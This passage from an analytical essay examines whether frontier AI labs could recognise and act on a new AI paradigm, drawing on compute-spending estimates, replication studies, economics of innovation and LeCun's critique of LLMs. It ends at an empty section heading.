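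DeepMind's neuroscience research has had a less visible effect. In 2020 its researchers and colleagues at Harvard reported evidence from mice that dopamine cells represent a range of possible rewards, not just the average. A reinforcement-learning method that DeepMind had helped develop already worked this way, so an idea from AI helped explain the brain. Researchers who can make that comparison could presumably also judge a new theory of the cortex. No public figure appears to exist for how many of them DeepMind now employs, or how much compute its neuroscience and reinforcement-learning groups receive.

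### Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) worked for years on the approach that LeCun favours. In June 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract descriptions of missing parts instead of their individual pixels. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. Meta released it as a research model, separate from its LLMs. That October the company cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, and LeCun left soon afterwards. The researchers who stayed should still be able to judge work like his, but there are no public figures for how many there are or how much compute they have.

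Anthropic's stated plan focuses more on automating research than on backing several paradigms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering document as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning that AI would do more and more of the work of improving AI. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Automated researchers might partly replace human specialists, since they could read and test far more outside papers than any human team. But they could also share the habits of the lab that trained them, and people would still choose which results deserve a large experiment. Anthropic is not known for a separate programme in brain-like AI or world models.

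The clearest evidence about xAI concerns its chips. Its parent company, SpaceX, has built data centres quickly and now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A company with chips to rent out could presumably run a few experiments on unusual methods, but there seems to be no public figure for how much of this work xAI does, if any.

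### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI's research on new network designs is also hard to assess from outside. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's architecture or the compute used in training, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell whether a design change in a later model came from an exploratory group or from routine work on the next release. The company's robotics research is much better documented.

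OpenAI's first robotics team trained a mechanical hand in simulation and had it manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. The researchers kept varying friction, object weight and other conditions in the simulation so that the hand would cope with surprises in the real world, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI wound the team down in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that robot data was limited and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI, as Shao (2026) recounts in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*; those methods led to ChatGPT.

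OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024, at first with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Early in 2026 it had about 100 people collecting data in three shifts at a San Francisco lab and was planning a second lab, according to *OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "OpenAI Robotics" and advertised 19 jobs. In November, Shao reported that the company had disbanded the team. Its researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to a larger product group under Greg Brockman.

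OpenAI said it made the decision because general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had unexpectedly proved able to control robots directly. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robot control on work such as Sora, a video generator that had to learn something about how objects move. Earlier general LLMs could break a job into steps such as "obtain a rag", but other software had to move the arm. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) explains that Astra, released in September, can specify the gripper's positions itself. One OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, which came out remarkably well after five attempts.

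*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded at 74.8% of attempts on a set of simulated handling tasks, against 51.0% for specialised robotics models. The higher score depended on running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Astra produced the movements directly, 宋 reports, it scored 66.3%, still well ahead of the specialised models.

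One can see this as successful integration, since the robotics researchers now work alongside the people who build OpenAI's strongest models. The company says the change will speed up robotics, and it still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI is also still hiring for robotics, although 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, counts only 15 robotics jobs among the company's more than 800 openings.

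The same events also look like OpenAI narrowing its research portfolio under financial pressure. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company had already dropped Sora to free compute for its core products. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter while preparing for a possible stock-market listing. The technical case is incomplete, because Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. O'Shei doubts that results in simulation will carry over to factories, and cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who points out that companies on factory floors collect data that general datasets can't reproduce. Other companies are still investing in specialised work. Google DeepMind has released Gemini Robotics 2, and Figure plans to train its robot models on up to 100,000 chips.

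Both readings seem partly right. Astra had beaten specialised models before OpenAI moved the researchers, so the company had a good technical reason to combine the work. But a group that might have developed a competitor to the general model now reports to the people who build it. The researchers preferred the video-based route in January, and by November that route had lost both its flagship model and the separate team that might have pursued it. If Astra's slowness proves hard to fix, fewer people at OpenAI will be free to show that another design works better.

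OpenAI's return to robotics is also a small test of lockout. After about four years out of the field, the company needed a partner and a large data laboratory to return. But the advance that changed its plans came from its general models. Leaving robotics did limited damage because the field later moved towards methods OpenAI knew well. A lab that had neglected theories of the cortex could not count on a similar shift towards methods it already knew.

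### How much compute goes to alternatives

Labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The rest went to small-scale tests, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

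These are rough estimates. For the Chinese companies, total spending comes from stock-market filings, but the cost of most training runs has to be calculated:

cost = number of operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Suppose a run takes 10^25 operations on the chips Denain and Wu assume, which peak at about 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieve 25% of that peak and cost $2 an hour, the run costs about $22 million. At 35% and $1.50 an hour it costs $12 million, and at 15% and $3 an hour it costs $56 million. Denain and Wu consider all these values reasonable. The breakdown for OpenAI relies on Epoch AI's use of reports about the company's total compute expenses.

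Even exact figures for research compute would not show how much goes to alternative paradigms, because the category includes both experiments on the best mixture of text for the next LLM and tests of a new learning rule. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is therefore an upper limit on its alternative research, and the true amount could be a tiny fraction of that. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and there is no public breakdown between LLM work and alternatives for any frontier lab.

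MiniMax is the closest example of such a split. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, used about 40% of the company's compute for final training runs in 2025. But Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, so this is weak evidence of how much a company will spend on a method with no customers.

Frontier labs could afford to explore new paradigms. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this will serve customers, but 1% of it would be $500 million, nearly half of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in its first major round. The decision would be harder when a new method needed a full-scale run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that frontier labs may prefer proven methods because they lose more if a risky run fails, whereas companies short of compute have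 a stronger reason to try risky ideas that might reduce how much they need. The large labs can still run more of the experiments that show whether an idea works at scale.

### Being able to judge a result and being ready to act on it

An in-house team is most useful to a lab because its members can assess an outside claim without first learning the field. DeepMind's world-model researchers could probably tell quickly whether a start-up had built a system that can plan or only a better renderer. DeepMind's reinforcement-learning staff could try to reproduce something like EfficientZero with tools they already have. This expertise could shorten the time a lab takes to notice an outside advance and decide what to do about it, perhaps from months to weeks.

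But this expertise is specific to a field, and 90 people working on world models may be little help in judging a theory of the cortex. The labs probably have the least expertise in brain-like AI, at least outside DeepMind. Byrnes expects benchmarks to give the least warning there too, so expert judgement would matter most. Even a neuroscientist who recognised the right theory would have to explain it to colleagues who had spent their careers on LLMs. A team that has spent years on one alternative may also be the first to dismiss another.

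An alternative research team also can't commit its lab to a new paradigm. It can run small experiments and argue for more, but other people control the large clusters and choose the next flagship model. In 2020 OpenAI had a robotics team that was as well placed as almost anyone to judge progress in the field, and the company closed it because language models looked more promising. That choice turned out well, but if the next important result had been in robotics, OpenAI would have lost much of its ability to recognise it.

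## How early evidence would reach the labs

Labs can learn about much outside research from published papers, and about some of the rest through job interviews, investor pitches and orders for chips. Some of these channels inform labs much earlier than others, and few reveal the whole method.

### Papers, conferences and benchmarks

Academics and hobbyists usually post papers on preprint servers without waiting for peer review, and many also post their code on GitHub. A lab can then study the whole method the same day. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm would come from this kind of work. The main delay comes before posting, since a project may take a year. A start-up may never post its work.

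A lab may also misjudge what a paper is about. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs describes the work with words that suggest safety, such as "robustness", "controllability" or "interpretability". Someone looking for more powerful learning methods might skip a paper described that way.

Conferences spread results more slowly than preprints because peer review takes months, and a paper has often been online for half a year by the time its authors present it. Lab staff who attend benefit mostly from conversation, through which they can learn who failed to reproduce a result and what a group plans to try next. Some also review submissions before publication, but conference rules require them to keep those submissions confidential.

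A benchmark score can attract attention quickly while revealing little about the method. Prizes sometimes require more disclosure. The ARC Prize, a contest built on visual reasoning puzzles, pays only entrants who publish their code. In June 2025 a small start-up, Sapient Intelligence, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model had solved about 40% of the contest's first set of puzzles, more than some far larger LLMs. The model had only 27 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The organisers tested it on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. They then ran several weeks of experiments and, about two months after the paper appeared, reported that an ordinary network of the same size did nearly as well, and that much of the performance came from a refinement loop that the paper had barely discussed.

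### Interviews and investors

Start-ups that publish little still have to recruit people and raise money. A job candidate from a start-up can't lawfully hand over its trade secrets, but an interviewer at a lab may learn which problem the candidate worked on and whether colleagues are leaving too. This can happen months before the start-up publishes anything. The information is vague, though, and unhappy employees are more likely to be looking for a job.

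A lab also knows a lot about people who used to work for it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Silver ran reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind for more than a decade before founding Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn reports that other DeepMind veterans have since joined Silver as cofounders. Google knows what these researchers tried at DeepMind, but not what they have found since leaving.

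Investors often hear a technical plan before there are any results, and venture firms commonly refuse to sign confidentiality agreements for a first pitch. Some of what they hear also becomes public. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders of Oak Lab explain why they want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They call synthetic data a big mistake, and they think the ideas behind their "continual backprop" algorithm can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

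A lab that listens to the episode learns which approach Oak Lab is pursuing and can look up the algorithm, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2024, but it doesn't learn whether the approach is working. Investors are likely to find that out before competitors do, when Oak Lab next needs money.

### What Google can learn from a customer's chips

Ineffable rents its computing power from Google, which also owns one of Ineffable's rival labs. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that the start-up had chosen Google Cloud as its "preferred cloud partner". *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls Google the exclusive partner, but Google's wording does not rule out others.

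The announcement already reveals that Ineffable will use one of Google's largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable's systems will generate experience, evaluate it and learn from it in real time, so the chips that run the model must work closely with those that train it.

Google can learn more from its own records. A 2023 version of Google Cloud's privacy notice lists what the company records about its customers, including payments, machine settings, usage, errors and crashes. These records should show how many chips Ineffable has reserved and when a large job starts or fails. An engineer could use them to estimate how much compute a training run used, and could probably tell one long run from hundreds of small experiments.

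The notice separates these records from customer data, meaning what customers store and process on the machines, such as code and trained models. Google's published terms are much stricter about customer data. Google's addendum for its Cameyo service allows it to process this data to provide, secure and monitor the service, and otherwise as the customer instructs. Law Insider's *Common use of Data Processing and Security Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from Google's cloud agreements that rules out access for any other purpose. These are standard terms, and a customer of Ineffable's size may have negotiated its own.

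Under terms like these, Google is not allowed to read Ineffable's code to find out how its learning method works. Usage records would not help much, since they contain no learning rule, reward or test score. They would look much the same for a month-long run on ten thousand chips whether the experiment succeeded or failed. Ineffable's engineers might reveal more if they shared logs while asking for help with a fault. A sudden order for ten times as many chips could also suggest that the method was working, although it might only mean that the company had raised more money. Google Cloud would still have to pass this information to Google DeepMind, and the clauses on customer data don't make clear whether it could share billing and usage records.

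Google is in a similar position with Thinking Machines, another well-funded research start-up, which has been a Google Cloud customer since 2025 (Google Cloud, 2026). In both cases the provider could learn of a large experiment before the public does, but only after the start-up has decided that its method is worth testing at that scale. The provider may learn nothing useful if the method needs few chips, because an order for the ten or so Nvidia chips that Byrnes has in mind would not stand out.

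### Small gains that vanish

A lab can find nearly everything that academics publish, but it can't tell from a paper alone whether the result matters. Researchers propose far more improvements than anyone adopts, and many of the gains disappear when others try to reproduce them.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer design behind most LLMs. They built every change in the same software, kept the training settings fixed, and compared the results with a standard model of 223 million parameters. With a few exceptions, they held either the number of parameters or operations about equal. The tests covered text prediction, three other language tasks and English–German translation.

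Most changes brought no meaningful gain. Most of those that helped were minor adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same software. To check for mistakes in their own versions, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. The six who replied all confirmed that the new version was correct.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with larger models and newer ideas. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), they tested 19 changes on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its scores varied by chance, and judged each change by its average score on 12 tasks. Six changes appeared to help. But if all 19 changes do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at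 least one passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. After they corrected for this, two of the six remained. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

The results from the larger models also gave some reason to trust small tests. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters still beat the standard model. But their order changed, and the best of them had ranked only seventh in the smaller test. Zhao and colleagues ran each larger model only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results suggest that small tests are better at showing whether a change helps than how much it helps.

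How good a change looks also depends on the measure. Two changes came within about 3% of the standard model at predicting text but scored 6 and 16 percentage points lower on the tasks. A lab that looked only at text prediction would have thought both were nearly as good as the standard model.

Another change, Attention Residuals, shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. The developers of the Chinese Kimi models had reported that it helped in a much larger model, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it lowered performance by 6 to 7 percentage points at both model sizes. It may need the larger scale, different training settings, or a detail that their version lacked. Fixed training settings make a comparison fair but put some methods at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues defend them by noting that when Narang's team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, 23 still fell short.

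These studies concern modest changes to one network design. A method that cut the cost of training a hundredfold would be far easier to distinguish from random variation. But a lab testing a new paradigm might have no standard software or known good settings, so it could more easily blame the idea for poor results caused by its implementation.

### Gains that appear only at scale

An important method may also look unremarkable in small models. Evidence for this comes from a dispute about how much AI algorithms have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

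Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain experimentally. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction. They also compared it with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they did not test raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

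Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that the switch to early transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that all the improvements together cut it by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total came from the switch to transformers and a better division of the budget between larger models and more data, both of which became more valuable as compute grew.

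This extrapolates a long way from tiny models, and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. Ho and colleagues had found little sign that such slopes changed over time, but they inferred this from published results, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly. The direction of the newer finding is more convincing than its exact multiples.

A lab that tested an early transformer at small scale would still have seen a clear advantage. Gundlach and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that some methods do worse than their rivals at small scale and better at large scale. Suppose a new method is a third as efficient as a transformer in a run of 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tested it only at 10^18 operations would reject it, even though it would pull ahead before 10^20 and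 be about five times as efficient at 10^22 and more than 40 times as efficient at 10^25.

In this invented example, a larger test of 10^22 operations would cost about $22,000 at the mid-range prices that Denain and Wu used. A lab could pay for hundreds of these, while an academic might struggle to pay for a few. In such cases the lab's chips would help it both recognise a method and scale it up, provided someone there thought the method worth a second test.

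The historical record may also overstate how often a method's value shows only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that the field may have developed methods suited to large scale because it was scaling up. Researchers with only a few chips have more reason to look for methods that work on a few chips. If they find one, a small test at a lab should show its value.

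### How many tests are enough

The difficulty of picking out a real advance depends on how many false ones surround it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one proposal in 1,000 is a real advance, and that a lab's test passes 80% of real advances and 5% of false ones. A pass is then 16 times as likely for a real advance as for a false one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 16:

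odds after n passes = (1 ÷ 999) × 16^n.

With 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are real, a lab that retests only what has passed so far would get these results on average:

| Tests passed | Real advances left | False ones left | Chance that a proposal is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

A manager who doubts a proposal after one success would be right about 98% of the time. After three successes, the manager should take the proposal seriously, but by then the lab will have rejected about half of the real advances.

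The lab could be more lenient and accept anything that passes two of three tests. It would then keep about nine of the ten real advances, along with about 72 false ones, and would need roughly twice as many tests. This makes sense if the next step is a $22,000 experiment, but not if it is a full-scale training run.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Three small experiments that use the same software and benchmark may all make the same mistake, in which case the second and third passes add little evidence. Requiring several passes also works against methods that need scale. If such a method had only a 20% chance of passing each small test, it would pass three independent tests less than 1% of the time. More tests of the same kind would make its rejection more likely, so the lab would need a different kind of test.

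### Reproduction by AI agents

Screening used to require a skilled person to read each paper, write the code and find out why it did not work. AI agents can now do much of this. They were still poor at it in 2025. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent OpenAI initially tested earned 21% of the available marks. Agents have since become far better programmers, and as of late 2026 they have made a first, small test of a clearly described method much cheaper.

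The saving depends on how much of the cost was labour. Each of Zhao and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters used eight chips for about 16 hours, which would cost roughly $260 at $2 per chip-hour. If an engineer's work on each proposal cost $5,000, testing 1,000 proposals would cost about $5.3 million, nearly all of it labour. If an agent did the same work for $200 per proposal, the total would fall below $500,000. The labour prices are guesses, but a frontier lab could easily afford either amount. The larger benefit may be that engineers would not have to leave other projects to test ideas that will probably fail.

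Agents save less on the later tests because they reduce the cost of programming but not of chips. At 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues needed 16 chips for about three days, which cost roughly $2,300. Agents also help people write more papers. If the number of proposals grew tenfold while the number of real advances stayed the same, a proposal that had passed all three tests would have a 29% chance of being real, instead of 80%.

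An agent also needs something definite to reproduce, such as a new transformer component, which comes with a formula and a familiar measure of success. A theory of the cortex may have only a toy simulation and no agreed test, so an agent could reproduce the simulation perfectly without learning whether the theory matters.

### Whether the decisive method would look like a niche interest

Easier screening would help labs least if the decisive method showed little sign of its importance until the end of its development. Byrnes expects this, and compares the method to probabilistic programming. He thinks its importance could remain unclear even if it had some profitable uses in robotics.

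In probabilistic programming, a programmer describes how some data might have arisen, including the random steps, and software works backwards from the data to the likely causes. NII (2026), a page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes MIT tools that need about 20 times fewer lines of code than expert handwritten programs, and hardware that can be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient on this kind of work. It also suggests that AI could scale far more efficiently this way than with large neural networks. By Byrnes's account, news of the next paradigm would look much like this, and most people at a frontier lab could read it and reasonably do nothing, because many fields have enthusiasts with impressive figures.

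Byrnes has two main reasons. First, a new method will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a lot. Second, LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas he expects a brain-like system to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. By the time such a system can do impressive intellectual work, he thinks, the hard part will be over, and only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, which a team of 30 could complete in a year or less.

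Critics such as Greenblatt reply that partial successes would appear earlier, perhaps in combination with LLMs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to models that reason step by step in 2024. A future general AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If it branches off from LLMs late in the tree, it will share most of their ancestry, so a lab's staff should be able to understand and test an early version.

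The transformer fits this reply well, since its advantage showed in small models and on a measure everyone already used. But labs can notice a partial success without being convinced by it. In the screening example, an early version that passed one test would be among about 500 proposals that had passed, and nearly all the others would be false positives.

A brain-like method might also first succeed in areas that labs hardly watch. The brain's most obvious advantage over current AI is that it learns from little experience, so an incomplete copy might first do well at learning a new game or controlling a robot after very little practice. EfficientZero's benchmark measured this kind of learning, and outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind cared about it.

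## Why a lab might see the evidence and not act

A lab can read an outsider's paper, reproduce the result and still not act on it. Its managers may expect the new method to take sales from a successful business. Because of how the lab divides work between teams, its engineers may mistake the method for a small variation on something familiar. Or the people who control the chips may not believe it will work. A competitor's success would soon persuade managers who were protecting a business, but it would do less to correct engineers who had misunderstood what the competitor built.

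### Profits that a new method would replace

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a competitive industry. The monopolist already earns a large profit, and the invention replaces some of it, so the monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

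Suppose a lab makes $10 billion a year in profit from LLMs. A new paradigm would raise that to $14 billion, before the equivalent of $6 billion a year in development costs, so the lab would lose money on the project. An outsider with no LLM business might make $9 billion a year before those costs by selling the new system in competition with the lab. That is more than the $6 billion needed to develop it, so the outsider would go ahead.

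But the lab's own profit would then fall, say to $3 billion. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that this threat can reverse Arrow's result. A lab that develops the paradigm first makes $14 billion instead of $3 billion. It therefore has $11 billion at stake, more than the outsider's $9 billion, because competition lowers prices.

The strength of this motive depends on how likely the lab thinks the outsider is to succeed. Call that probability p, and assume that the lab can head the outsider off by acting. Before development costs, the lab's yearly gain from acting, in billions of dollars, is

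14 − [3p + 10(1 − p)] = 4 + 7p.

This exceeds the $6 billion cost only if p is above about 29%. A lab that gave the outsider a 10% chance would stay with LLMs, which would be the right decision given its estimate.

The lab should also consider the chance that another large company takes up the method. *ChatGPT and Claude?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April 2026, so no lab could assume that its competitors would ignore that approach. Frontier labs also differ from Arrow's monopolist. OpenAI has been making large losses, and it could presumably sell a new kind of AI to its existing customers. A paradigm that needed very little compute would be a bigger problem, because the lab would keep its customers but its long data-centre contracts would be worth much less. Apart from that case, the replacement effect is probably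 a weak reason for a frontier lab to ignore a new paradigm.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied companies that wanted a new technology, spent heavily on it and still failed. The companies made photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A different company took the lead in nearly every new generation of machines, although many of the parts stayed much the same and the main change was in how they worked together.

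In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a mask carrying the circuit pattern against the wafer. Proximity aligners, the next generation, hold the mask slightly away from the wafer so that the mask lasts longer. Kasper sold machines that could do this, but its engineers saw them as contact aligners with an extra mechanism for setting the gap. They did not see how many other parts had to change to keep the gap accurate. When Canon brought out a successful proximity aligner, Kasper's engineers evaluated it and decided it was a copy of their own machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

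Henderson and Clark argue that a company's teams, and the questions they habitually ask each other, come to mirror the product it makes. This saves time while the product's basic design stays the same. When the design changes, each team still checks its own part and finds little that is new.

Frontier labs divide their work in a similar way. Some people pre-train a model, others refine it in post-training, and others test it and run it for customers. Oak Lab, the start-up that wants agents to keep learning from their own experience, would remove the boundary between training and use. Its approach uses familiar components, including neural networks, rewards and reinforcement learning. At a frontier lab, it might be nobody's job to judge that approach as a whole. A post-training team might see a slow version of its own work, while the people who run the model would see a product that keeps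 changing after they have tested it.

AI labs are younger than most manufacturers and reorganise often, and a few researchers can build a prototype without asking every team to change. Henderson and Clark also studied only one industry. But Kasper's experts examined the competing machine and still misjudged it, so employing specialists doesn't guarantee that a lab will judge a new paradigm correctly.

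### Methods that suit the chips

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks took over only in the early 2010s, after people began running them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

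Today's chips can favour LLMs over methods that need less computation. Suppose a brain-like method needs a tenth as many operations as an LLM, but today's chips perform those operations at a fiftieth of the speed. Training it would take five times as long on the same chips, so a lab that compared training costs would reject it. If the lab compared the number of operations instead, it might consider designing a different chip, which could take years.

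A start-up can try to get around the problem of unsuitable chips by joining a chip maker. World Labs (2026) gave "getting closer to the hardware" as one reason for agreeing to join AMD. But some alternatives to LLMs don't have this problem. The newest systems based on LeCun's ideas, for example, use transformers, so unsuitable chips can't explain much of his disagreement with Meta.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

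The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used software that groups articles by topic to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death.

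Articles by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Articles by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6%, which made up for the fall within five years. The number of these newcomers' articles among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't grow. The growth came from articles that cited no earlier work in the subfield, which suggests that the newcomers brought ideas from elsewhere.

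Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used grants or journals to keep newcomers out of their fields. Fewer than 1% of these scientists sat on a panel that reviewed federal grant applications. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to put newcomers off. After an eminent scientist died, close collaborators could still limit entry, especially in fields that had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

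An 8.6% rise is modest, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields with a different structure. They also studied ordinary progress within a settled framework. Earlier tests found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept paradigm-shifting ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that once a real paradigm shift has emerged, scientists lose too much by ignoring it. That favours the view that labs would absorb one, though Byrnes is worried about the period before the evidence is that clear.

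The deterrent effect is still relevant to a lab. A lab employee who disagrees with the research director needs chips that the director controls, whereas a biologist who disagrees with a famous colleague can work at another university. Some sceptics will leave instead, as Louis Castricato did after deciding that LLM research was now "just applications", as he told the Associated Press. If enough people like him leave or never apply, almost everyone at a lab could be confident in LLMs without anybody having suppressed an argument.

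### LeCun's case against LLMs

Yann LeCun had chips, staff and seniority at Meta, and his objections to LLMs were public for years, so everyone there must have known about them. He accepts that LLMs are useful. But he argues that they work in the "discrete world of text" and can't predict the consequences of their actions, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

Part of his argument is about data. At a conference in July 2026 he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In earlier talks he gave the arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the total is

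16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes,

roughly as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, though, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. Children who are born blind also learn to reason and plan.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but models that write out intermediate steps can go back and correct themselves, so the argument now looks weak. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact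 of superintelligence on humans* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, wrote on his website in November 2026 that he had guided Claude through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A mathematical proof is a sequence of symbols, but LeCun's remaining objection concerns the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, accepts that predicting what comes next has worked astonishingly well for language, but says the approach works poorly on data from cameras and other sensors because so much of that data is unpredictable. For example, someone watching a glass slide off a table can predict that it will break, but not where every piece will land. A model that has to predict every pixel spends much of its capacity trying to predict where the pieces will land.

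In 2022 LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative. One network turns each image into an abstract representation. Another predicts the next representation, taking the agent's action into account, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations. The representations can then leave out details that the system can't predict. Giving every image the same representation would make prediction easy but useless, so developers add a rule that keeps the representations varied. To plan, the system represents its goal in the same way and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that goal.

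This design has some independent support. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes research that attributes JEPA's success at planning to the combination of predicting abstract representations and taking actions into account. But LeCun also said that generative models that try to predict every detail of the future will fail, and such models have kept improving. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announces a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video, keeps it consistent in three dimensions and gets better with more training compute. Pixel prediction has gone further than LeCun's warning implied, though this doesn't show that Atlas can plan as well as a JEPA system.

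### What Meta chose

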